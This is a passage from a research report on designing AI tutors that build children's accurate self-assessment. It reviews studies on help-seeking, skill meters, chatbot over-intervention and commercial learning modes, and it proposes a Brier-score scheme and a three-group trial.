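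Better help-seeking was meant to lead to more learning. The project's page, *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, lists improving help-seeking and improving students' knowledge of the subject as separate goals, and the results support separating them. In a classroom evaluation of the full package, students learned more about how to seek help, but they learned no more geometry than other students and did not seek help any better when working on paper.

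One explanation is that students knew what to do but had little reason to do it. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes the team's suggestion that students may prefer a right answer now to a benefit later, and may "already have the right metacognitive skills in place". This explanation fits well with the German ninth-graders, who wanted an AI tutor to check their understanding but then rarely asked it to.

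The rules may also have been wrong. EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015) describes a later study in which Roll and his colleagues analysed over 6,000 steps by 38 students using the geometry tutor. They compared each student's behaviour on some steps with the same student's behaviour on others, so differences between keen and reluctant students could not explain the results. Asking for help on challenging steps was associated with better performance later. But when students knew very little about a skill, they did better later if they had tried and failed than if they had asked for help, which is what the Help Tutor would have told them to do.

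### Showing students what the program thinks they know

A Cognitive Tutor continually estimates how well a student has mastered each skill they need. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) explains that the program displays these estimates in a "Skill Meter" and uses them to choose problems until the student has mastered every skill.

The estimates come from the same kind of calculation that shows how much a confident mistake should damage trust in a speaker. Suppose the program starts with a 50% chance that a student has mastered a skill. It assumes that students who have mastered it still slip up 10% of the time, and that those who haven't get it right by luck 20% of the time. If she gets the next step right, the chance that she has mastered the skill rises to

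(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

If she gets it wrong, the chance falls to 11%. The program then raises the estimate a little, because she may have learned something from the step. It normally treats a request for a hint as a wrong answer, so the estimate measures what she can do without help.

A student who can see this estimate could use it to correct her own. But Yanjin Long and Aleven found in earlier surveys and interviews that experienced users looked at their skill bars often but didn't use them to think about what they knew. Students saw the tutor's estimate in the bars before they had made their own.

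In *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2013), the researchers therefore hid the bars until the student had judged herself. After each equation, she rated from 1 to 7 how well she could solve equations of that type, said whether she had mastered them, and picked her weakest skill. She could then open the display and watch the bars move to their new positions. This resembles the calibration practice that seemed to help seven-year-olds, but the student compares her judgement with the program's estimate instead of a test result.

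Long and Aleven tried this with 62 seventh-graders over five lessons and analysed the 56 who finished. Some students also chose which type of equation to do next, but that made no clear difference to their test scores. The table averages the groups with and without this choice.

| Group | Equations before | Equations after | True-false questions before | True-false questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
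| Self-assessment and skill bars | 50% | 70% | 48% | 53% |
| Neither | 42% | 63% | 41% | 41% |

The students with skill bars scored significantly higher on the final test as a whole. Long and Aleven conclude that the bars improved learning, but the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Both groups improved by about 20 points on the equations. The significant difference was on the true-false questions, which tested understanding, but about half of that gap existed before the lessons began. Neither group did much better on those questions than they would have by guessing.

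The students with skill bars did not get better at judging their own ability, either. Before solving each equation on the test, students rated how well they could solve it. Afterwards, both groups' ratings were typically off by the equivalent of about 36 percentage points.

A second, larger experiment brought the total to 302 students in grades 7 and 8. This time the skill bars did not help students overall. Students with the bars learned more only when they also had a say in which problems they did. This makes sense if self-assessment helps mainly by improving what a student does next, because a student who realises she is weak at brackets gains little if the program picks all her problems. But the first experiment did not show the same pattern, so the finding needs repeating.

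Lee, Stinar and colleagues (2025) had more success with an AI tool that trains people to predict their own performance (*Learning Behaviors Mediate the Effect of AI-powered Support for Metacognitive Calibration*). In a randomised trial with 133 participants, those who used the tool had learning gains 8.9% higher than the control group's. Among participants who started out overconfident, calibration improved 4.1% more with the tool than in the control group.

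The participants were learning college-level material, so this isn't evidence about children. The calibration result is also fragile, because it applies only to the overconfident participants and only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). Participants seem to have learned more because they changed how they studied, which again suggests that a judgement helps only if it changes what a learner does. But the researchers did not assign people to study in different ways, so they can't be sure that these changes caused the better learning.

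Constantly asking children how sure they are interrupts them, and their answers may be unreliable. Ruan (2025), in *AI-driven estimation and enhancement of metacognitive monitoring to improve mathematical learning*, tried to estimate from children's facial expressions how well they were monitoring their work. In a study of 215 children aged 7 to 12, those whose support depended on this estimate learned more maths than those whose support depended on a conventional one. Both groups got support, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the face-based support is than none. It also measured learning, not whether the children judged themselves more accurately. Many parents would object to a tutor that films their child's face.

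### Can a language model hold back?

A child halfway through a problem may need another minute more than a hint. Older tutoring systems mostly gave hints only when the child clicked for one, but a language model has to decide what to do each time the child writes something.

*MetaCLASS* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) tested how well models make this decision. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,015 conversations between a student and a coach about maths problems, following a plan for what the coach should do at each point. The coach had 11 options, including asking about the student's goal, asking why she was hesitating, and staying silent. Nine other models then read part of a conversation and chose the coach's next move.

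The coach was meant to stay silent in 41.7% of turns. The four larger models chose silence in only 6.6%, although their instructions specified roughly 35% to 50%. They asked the student far too often to look back on how she had solved the problem.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the coach was supposed to intervene in 58.3% of turns, and the larger models intervened in 93.4%, or 1.6 times as often. Liu and colleagues write that current models intervene six to ten times more often than is appropriate, but even a model that intervened in every turn would do so only 1.7 times as often as planned. The factor of six describes how much less often the models stayed silent than they were supposed to.

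The models did poorly on the task as a whole. Across all the problems, the best model chose the planned move 39.5% of the time, less than the 41.7% a coach would have scored by never saying anything.

No real students took part, so it is harder to say what this means for a real child. A move counted as "right" if it matched the plan. Two experts checked 30 conversations and agreed that the conversations followed their plans, but this doesn't show that the plans would help anyone learn. Silence is also ambiguous in a chat, since a child who has just sent a message may think the tutor has broken.

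The nine models were also much weaker than the best ones now available. A version of one model that reasons before answering recognised 29% of the turns that called for silence, while a version that answers without reasoning first recognised 6%. Better models may therefore hold back more, though they would have to improve a lot.

### Asking a chatbot for less

A student who asks for less help can also get less. Abdelghani and colleagues point out that human tutors usually ask a student to clarify a vague question, while language models tend to just answer it. They also cite research in which children put less effort into their questions when the person they were asking seemed friendly and unlikely to judge them. Most chatbots always give that impression.

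*HelpCoach* (Jin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined the questions that 44 undergraduates asked a chatbot while learning web programming. Fewer than a quarter of the questions made clear both what the student needed to know and what kind of help they wanted, such as a hint or an example. Students who thought their questions were precise did not ask more precise questions than other students. When students asked for a particular kind of help, the chatbot added other kinds about two-thirds of the time.

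HelpCoach is an add-on that rates each question before it goes to the chatbot. If a student types "Error?", it prompts her to rewrite the question and offers a few likely topics and kinds of help. Students who already ask precise questions don't get the prompt. Jin and colleagues tested it with 40 college students who had all first had some training in asking for help. They also changed the chatbot to keep more closely to what students asked for. The table counts only students' first drafts, before any prompting.

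| Measure | HelpCoach | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Precise questions, first task | 57% | 41% |
| Precise questions, second task | 65% | 34% |
| Precise questions a week later, without HelpCoach | 44% | 32% |
| Gain on a six-question test, same day | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Gain on the same test, a week later | 1.9 | 0.3 |

A week later, the students who had used HelpCoach remembered significantly more than those who had not, but they were no longer reliably better at asking questions. This is almost the reverse of what happened with the Help Tutor. But only 17 of the 20 students with HelpCoach and 13 of the 20 without it came back for the second session. If the students without HelpCoach who didn't return were the more capable ones, the difference in memory would look larger than it was. Students with HelpCoach also did not report managing their own learning any better than the others.

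Nobody seems to have tested HelpCoach with children, but its menus might suit them. Abdelghani and colleagues cite research suggesting that children can pick out a useful question by age seven but cannot make up their own until about ten. A seven-year-old might therefore be able to choose "show me an example" from a list, even if she wouldn't think to type it.

The alternative is to teach children to ask better questions before they use a chatbot. The workshop for French teenagers is the most encouraging example, but the second Help Tutor study is better evidence of whether a habit will last, because it followed students for a month rather than two days.

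### When explaining first backfires

Lepennetier, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Learning*, tested whether students learn more from a chatbot if they first have to explain the topic in their own words. The participants were engineering and computer-science students learning how wind turbines work. One group read an 18-page document, another talked to an AI system, and a third did a short self-explanation task before using the AI.

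The students who explained first did worse than both other groups on questions about applying what they had learned to new situations. The loss was greatest among those who knew least about the topic. There was only weak evidence that the groups differed in how much they overrated their knowledge.

Lepennetier and colleagues had expected the task to help. Perhaps beginners knew too little to explain wind turbines, so they put their effort into inventing an account that they then had to unlearn. This seems to conflict with the geometry data, in which students who knew very little did better after trying and failing than after asking for help. But the geometry tutor shows students immediately when a step is wrong. Students who write a wrong explanation may go on believing it. Feedback seems to matter, since in a calculus study, students who explained their reasoning and got a language model's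 comments on it did better at applying what they had learned.

Asking people to answer before they search has been shown to lower their inflated expectations. This improves self-assessment, but it may hinder learning when the topic is new, as most topics are for children. A ten-year-old in her first week of fractions is more like the students who had never thought about wind turbines than those who had. If a tutor made her explain fractions before giving any help, she might learn only that she can't explain them.

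## How could a tutor build accurate self-assessment, and how would one test it?

Before helping with a problem, a tutor could have the child try it and say how sure she is. Later, it could show her how often she was right. Some evidence supports most parts of this design, but nobody has tested them all together with children. A proper trial would need more than a thousand children, or about four thousand if researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual children.

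### The parts of the design

In the table, "tested" means that researchers tried a feature with school-age children and measured how well the children judged themselves. "Partly tested" means that the evidence comes mainly from adults, or is about learning rather than self-assessment.

| What the tutor does | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an attempt before helping | Partly tested | Adults who answered questions before searching for them expected lower scores on a later quiz |
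| Asks for confidence, then shows it beside the result | Tested, with mixed results | Seven-year-olds' resolution seemed to improve a little, but kindergarteners' did not reliably improve |
| Gives the least help that works | Partly tested | Guardrails prevented most of the harm to exam scores in the Turkish trial |
| Withdraws help over time | Untested | No trial seems to have varied this in an AI tutor and measured self-assessment |
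| Sets regular problems with no help | Partly tested | A mastery rule may have helped students learn slightly more from an AI tutor |
| Says when it is unsure | Partly tested | Learners accepted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that expressed uncertainty |

The tutor should record the child's confidence before it helps, because help may make her a worse judge of her own answers. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence predicted accuracy less well among people who had asked an AI for advice than among those who hadn't. This is weak evidence, since each person did only four tasks and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

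Deciding how much to help is harder. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) uses Koedinger and Aleven's term for this problem, the "assistance dilemma". The tutor must give enough help to get a student unstuck without doing the thinking for her. One answer is for the tutor to start with a question about the child's own attempt, then give a hint, then the next step, and only then a full solution, followed by a similar problem for her to do alone.

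Language models are bad at keeping to the lowest levels of help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) studies when models step in and how much they reveal, and Liu and colleagues found that models rarely stayed silent when they should have. It may therefore be safer to let ordinary software decide when the next level of help becomes available, and use the model only to word the hint. To withdraw help gradually, the software could start each new problem one level below what the child needed on the previous problem.

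The software should also choose the no-help problems at random from everything the child has been practising. If she chose them herself, she might pick the easy ones, and her record would then overstate what she can do.

It also seems useful to show learners how much help they have been taking. In their fraction experiment, Maier and colleagues showed some of the adults, between problems, how much they had relied on the assistant and what that meant for their skills. Their odds of asking for a full answer fell by about half, and their odds of solving a problem on the later unaided test rose by 51%, which would raise a 60% chance to 69%. Other people earned 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help and only 1 point if they had asked for the whole solution. The points had no detectable effect. The feedback is therefore a way to get people to practise, but it did not significantly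 improve their calibration or resolution.

The last feature depends on the tutor detecting when it may be wrong. Since a model's stated confidence is unreliable, the software could have it solve each problem several times and warn the child if the answers differ. Researchers would then need to check that children understand the warning. They could adapt the method in *Learning to Trust* (2026), where adults judged whether an AI was right with its stated confidence as their only useful clue. For some participants, the AI was systematically overconfident or underconfident.

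Orticio and colleagues found that children check more after hearing obvious falsehoods, so the tutor could also include a few solutions that contain an error and tell the child there is one to find. Hiding errors in its real answers would be a bad idea, because the child might learn the errors.

### From faces to percentages

The tutor can ask children of about four to six "Do you know, or are you guessing?" and let them answer by pointing to one of two pictures. The question may work better if somebody needs the answer, because when a partner was relying on them to name a toy, many three-year-olds admitted that they didn't know.

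For kindergarteners, an AI that advises an adult may work better than one that talks to the child. Kindergarteners did not reliably benefit from a recorded voice that commented on their confidence, although similar feedback from a person had helped in an earlier study. The Stanford SCALE Initiative describes one such system, Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during online chats. In a trial with 1,000 elementary-school students, those whose tutors had the system were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. Tutors with the system also more often asked students to explain their thinking. Those students were old enough to type, so a version for kindergarteners would need its own trial.

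From about age seven, a child can show how sure she is of each answer by pointing to one of several faces, and the tutor can track how often she is right when she picks each face. If she has chosen the happiest face, meaning "very sure", 20 times and been right 14 times, the tutor can show her 20 happy faces with ticks on 14 of them. She then learns how often she has been right when she felt very sure, without having to understand percentages.

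By about ten, a child can answer the question "If you had ten answers you felt this sure about, how many would be right?" The tutor can wait to ask for percentages until she is comfortable with them in maths. These ages are estimates, and children of the same age differ a lot.

### Twenty minutes of fractions

Suppose a ten-year-old is learning to add fractions, which her teacher introduced last week. The tutor begins the session with four problems and gives no help. After each problem, the child says how sure she is of her answer.

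| Problem | Her answer | How sure, out of 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 + 2/4 | 3/4 | 9 | Right |
| 1/2 + 1/4 | 3/4 | 8 | Right |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 2/5 | 9 | Wrong |
| 2/3 + 1/4 | 3/7 | 6 | Wrong |

She sees the last column only after she finishes all four problems. If she had seen each result immediately, a wrong answer might simply have made her less confident about the next problem, as it did with preschoolers. Her confidence averaged 8 out of 10, and she got half of the problems right. But the answer she was least sure of was wrong, and the tutor points out that her doubt was justified.

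Before explaining her mistake, the tutor asks whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. She works out that it is less, so it can't be the answer, because she started with a half and added something. She still doesn't know what to do, so she picks "Give me a hint" from a menu. The hint is to cut both fractions into pieces of the same size. She tries sixths and gets 5/6.

The tutor waits while the student works on 1/3 + 1/4. She gets 7/12 without a hint, then corrects the answer she gave for 2/3 + 1/4. When she photographs her working, the software can't tell whether one digit is a 1 or a 7, so it shows her its reading, warns that it may be wrong and asks her to check.

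The session ends with two more problems, which she does without help. She solves 1/2 + 2/5 and is 8 out of 10 sure. The other problem is 7 × 8, which she practised last month. She writes 54 but is only 5 out of 10 sure. The tutor lets her check any answer she doubts before it shows the results, so she adds 7 to 49 and changes her answer to 56.

Finally, the tutor asks how many of four problems like today's she could solve on her own tomorrow. She says three. Tomorrow's session will start with four such problems, and she will see her prediction next to her score.

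### A score that rewards honesty

If the tutor gives points for good judgement, the scoring rule must not tempt the child to exaggerate. The Brier score that researchers have used to test language models works well for this. The penalty for each answer is the squared gap between her confidence and the outcome (1 or 0). If her real chance of being right is *p* and she says *q*, she can expect a penalty of

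*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

What she says affects only the second part, which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, she expects a penalty of

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

if she says 60%, and

0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

if she says 90%. So candour pays.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were just the gap, her average penalty would be 0.48 for saying 60% and only 0.40 for saying 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty.

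The Brier score also separates the three children from the start of the report, who each got six out of ten right. Child A, who was 90% sure of everything, has an average penalty of 0.33. Child C, who was 60% sure of everything, has 0.24. Child B, who was 80% sure of the right answers and 30% sure of the wrong ones, has 0.06, because the score depends on resolution as well as calibration.

A child may not notice that honest estimates score better in the long run, because exaggerating earns her a higher score on each problem she gets right. If she has a 60% chance on each of ten problems, saying 90% every time will score higher than saying 60% about one time in six. The tutor should therefore show her totals over several weeks. It could also turn penalties into points out of 100, so that an answer she is 90% sure of earns 99 points if it is right and 19 if it is wrong.

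Schools should not give marks or prizes for these points. A child who knows more will usually earn more of them even if she is no better at judging herself, and a child who deliberately writes nonsense and says she is 0% sure gets a perfect score. Points also don't show a child how likely she is to be right. Adults who were offered a bonus for accurately estimating the score they got using ChatGPT still got it wrong.

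### What the learning modes do in late 2026

The main chatbots already have parts of this design. ChatGPT has a Study Mode that responds with guiding questions and hints and can quiz the student. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the company designed it with college students in mind and let students turn it off mid-conversation. At launch, Study Mode was a set of written instructions to the ordinary model, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would make its behaviour inconsistent.

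OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for younger users. People get this version automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if the company's software judges them to be under 18. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework, it can steer them to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Study Hours", when Study Mode is on by default.

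Google's equivalent is Gemini's Guided Learning, the feature from the Sierra Leone trial. In November 2026, Google began adding it to Google Classroom around the world for schools that already had Gemini turned on. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) also reports a pilot in Google Search for selected American schools. Google plans to turn its AI products off by default for school pupils, leaving administrators to turn them on, but does not expect to make this change until early 2027. *Google promises to stop doing students' homework for them* (Meltzer, 2026) reports that when Gemini is on in Classroom, it will run in Guided Learning mode, and that schools that want no AI at all will have to give up Google Search.

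Anthropic's Claude also has learning modes, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* describes as favouring guided discovery over immediate solutions. But the company's free offer to American schools, announced in *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026), is for teachers and other staff.

These modes prompt students to do some thinking before giving them answers, and Study Mode includes what OpenAI calls "metacognitive prompts". Neither of OpenAI's announcements mentions a record of how sure a student was alongside how well she did without help, which is the feature that matters most for self-assessment. The education researcher Adam Dubé told Children and Screens, an American research institute, that no commercial system he had seen really makes students think more deeply about their own work.

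There is a little evidence that learning modes help students learn. Rojas reports preliminary results from a half-day trial with more than 300 students at the University of Tokyo. Those who used ordinary online resources to study statistics improved by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. The trial did not include children, and a gain in test scores within half a day is weak evidence about whether students know what they can do alone.

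### A rival that just answers

A child who finds the tutor slow can open another chatbot. Education Week pointed out in 2025 that students could switch Study Mode off, and Meltzer notes that students can easily use ChatGPT on their own devices, regardless of what their school has installed. Maier and colleagues cite research in which users got around guardrails when an unrestricted assistant was available.

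No tutor can prevent this, but two measures would make it matter less. The first is a short weekly paper quiz in class, with students predicting their scores before they start. A child who has copied her homework from a chatbot would then see the gap between her predicted and actual scores. The second is teaching students to use a plain chatbot well. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), computing students learned to write prompts that would help them learn. Before the lesson, the more confident students were no better at writing these prompts than the others, but afterwards they were. The study measured confidence with only a few questions, so this finding needs to be replicated.

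Training has limits, though. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) taught some engineering students in Tehran to use a chatbot as a tutor. The trained students asked about the reasoning, not just the answer, in every practice session the researchers coded, compared with 22% of sessions for untrained students. But they tested themselves in only 26% of sessions, not reliably more than the untrained students' 11%. If students seldom test themselves even after training, the tutor has to set the tests.

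### Irritation and overload

A child who is asked "How sure are you?" forty times an evening will probably get annoyed and tap the same face every time. If the tutor instead asks about five problems a day, it will have 100 ratings after four school weeks. That is nearly always enough to estimate her success rate on those problems to within ten percentage points, though measuring resolution would take longer. The tutor should choose the problems at random and ask before she knows whether she is right.

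Tutors that talk too much are also annoying. In *Study Modes*, Edtech Insiders tested the learning modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that they asked several questions at once and answered short questions with at least 150 to 200 words. Those models are now old, but a ten-year-old needs any model to ask one question at a time.

The problem is more serious for beginners, who may gain nothing from an attempt if they have no idea where to start. Students who had to explain wind turbines before getting help from an AI later did worse at applying what they had learned. Maier and colleagues also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. For a new topic, the tutor should probably show a worked example first and then ask the student to attempt a similar problem. She would give her first confidence rating with that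 attempt, when she has something to judge.

### What companies count

A company that measures success by message counts, minutes of use or satisfaction may decide that a good tutor is failing. A child who needs less help each week sends fewer messages, and she may give a higher rating to a chatbot that finishes her homework. Liu and colleagues warn that helpfulness ratings cannot be used to detect a tutor that steps in too often, and that students may prefer such a tutor.

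The problem starts when the underlying model is trained, before anyone designs a tutor. Kevin McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Meltzer that by default the company trains models to be assistants "that can do the work for the user". A school buying a tutor could ask the supplier, for example, what share of problems children solve without help a week after practising them, and how accurately the children predicted their results. A supplier that already regularly sets problems for children to solve without help would have both figures.

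### A trial with three groups

The trial should compare an ordinary AI tutor, the redesigned tutor and practice without AI. If children with the ordinary tutor judge their own knowledge less accurately than children without AI, constant help does distort self-assessment. If children with the redesigned tutor are more accurate than those without AI, a tutor can strengthen it. Comparing only the two tutors could show which was better, but not whether either was better than practice without AI.

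Ten- and eleven-year-olds would be a good first group, since they can say how many answers out of ten they expect to get right. They would practise maths for a school year, either with their assigned tutor or without AI. Researchers would test everyone on paper, with no tools, at the end of the year and again about four months later. The children would predict their score before each test and rate their confidence in each answer after giving it. They could then choose some answers to recheck, which would show whether they act on their doubts.

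The researchers should report test scores alongside calibration and resolution. Suppose children without AI score 60% and expect 70%, while children with the redesigned tutor score 50% and expect 50%. The second group is perfectly calibrated but has learned less, so the researchers should not count this result as a success.

Children with the redesigned tutor would also have had a year's practice at rating their confidence, and might do better just because they knew the scale, so the test should use a different one, as the Bern researchers did. It should also include a subject the children had not practised with the tutor, such as reading, to see whether any improvement carries over.

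### How many children?

A reasonable aim is to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If children's overconfidence has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a difference of 4 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 393 children,

or 1,179 in all.

This assumes that researchers assign children one by one. Classmates would then have different tutors and could easily share them, so it would be cleaner to assign whole classes. But children in the same class resemble one another, partly because they have the same teacher, so each extra classmate adds less information. If a tenth of the variation is between classes (a within-class correlation of 0.10) and each class has 25 children, the sample must grow by a factor of

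1 + 24 × 0.10 = 3.4.

Each group then needs about 1,340 children, or 54 classes. The whole trial would need 162 classes and about 4,000 children, plus extra to allow for children who move away or miss a test. This is large but possible, since the NUMI trial in Tennessee had more than 6,000 students.

The test must also be long enough, because the noise in a short one hides real differences. If half of the variation in children's scores is noise, the trial needs twice as many children to detect the same real effect. Asking forty questions over two days would cost much less than adding another 4,000 children to the trial. Most of the questions should require written answers, to limit lucky guesses.

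The closest study to this trial so far is by Amanlou and colleagues. It had the three groups needed: no AI, unrestricted AI, and AI with training and rules for using it well. All students took quizzes without help, and a final exam two weeks after the last quiz. Students who used the AI in the guided way seemed to judge their own understanding more accurately. But the researchers analysed only 37 students, in groups of 12 or 13. By the formula above, a trial with groups of 12 can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. The researchers also moved four students between groups based on how those students had actually used the AI, so the groups may have differed in motivation. A larger trial should compare children by the group they were assigned to, even if some ignored the tutor.

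It would be hard to keep the third group from using AI, because researchers can control what children use in lessons but not at home. Researchers should therefore ask about home use and, where families agree, record it. If most children in that group use a chatbot every evening, the trial will underestimate both harm and benefit.

Researchers should run smaller experiments before a large trial of the complete design, because the large trial could show that the design works but not which features are worth including. They could give all the children the same tutor, randomly turn one feature on or off for each child, such as the confidence question or the weekly no-help problems, and test the children a month later.

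### What governments ask for

England's Department for Education has the most relevant official guidance. Its *Generative AI* (2026), product safety standards updated in January, includes a section on cognitive development. It says products for learners should ask for an attempt or an explanation first, start with hints and partial steps, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Students should meet some friction, or need a teacher's approval, before switching to a mode that gives answers more freely. Products should also report to teachers how often students ask the system to do their thinking, for example by clicking to reveal a solution or pasting in an answer.

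The standards also support the design by stating that products should not express "absolute, or unjustified confidence" or try to prolong use. Products should also avoid phrases such as "I think", so that children don't mistake the software for a person. A tutor in England should therefore express doubt with words like "This answer may be wrong" instead of "I'm not sure".

The standards may be too strict about worked examples. They expect products not to give complete ones by default, except in specific cases such as reviewing earlier work. But a beginner may need an example before she can make a useful attempt, and a child working at home might not have a teacher to provide one.

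The standards come close to requiring the evidence that the trial would produce. Under them, developers should have experts monitor how the product affects learners' development, and should publish a "child-development impact plan" with their hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. Suppliers should support any claims with robust evidence. But the standards don't require a randomised trial or a test without the tool, and they don't mention calibration or resolution, so a developer could publish a plan that uses satisfaction as an outcome measure.

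It is also unclear how many products meet the standards. When the standards came out, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools did not yet comply. The department is now working with the University of Oxford to collect examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*.

In the United States, the argument is mostly about access. Meltzer reports that New York and Los Angeles are severely restricting students' use of AI, and that the federal government may give internet subsidies only to schools that set limits or let parents opt out. These restrictions could make a trial easier, because a district about to allow a tutor in some classes could choose those classes at random.
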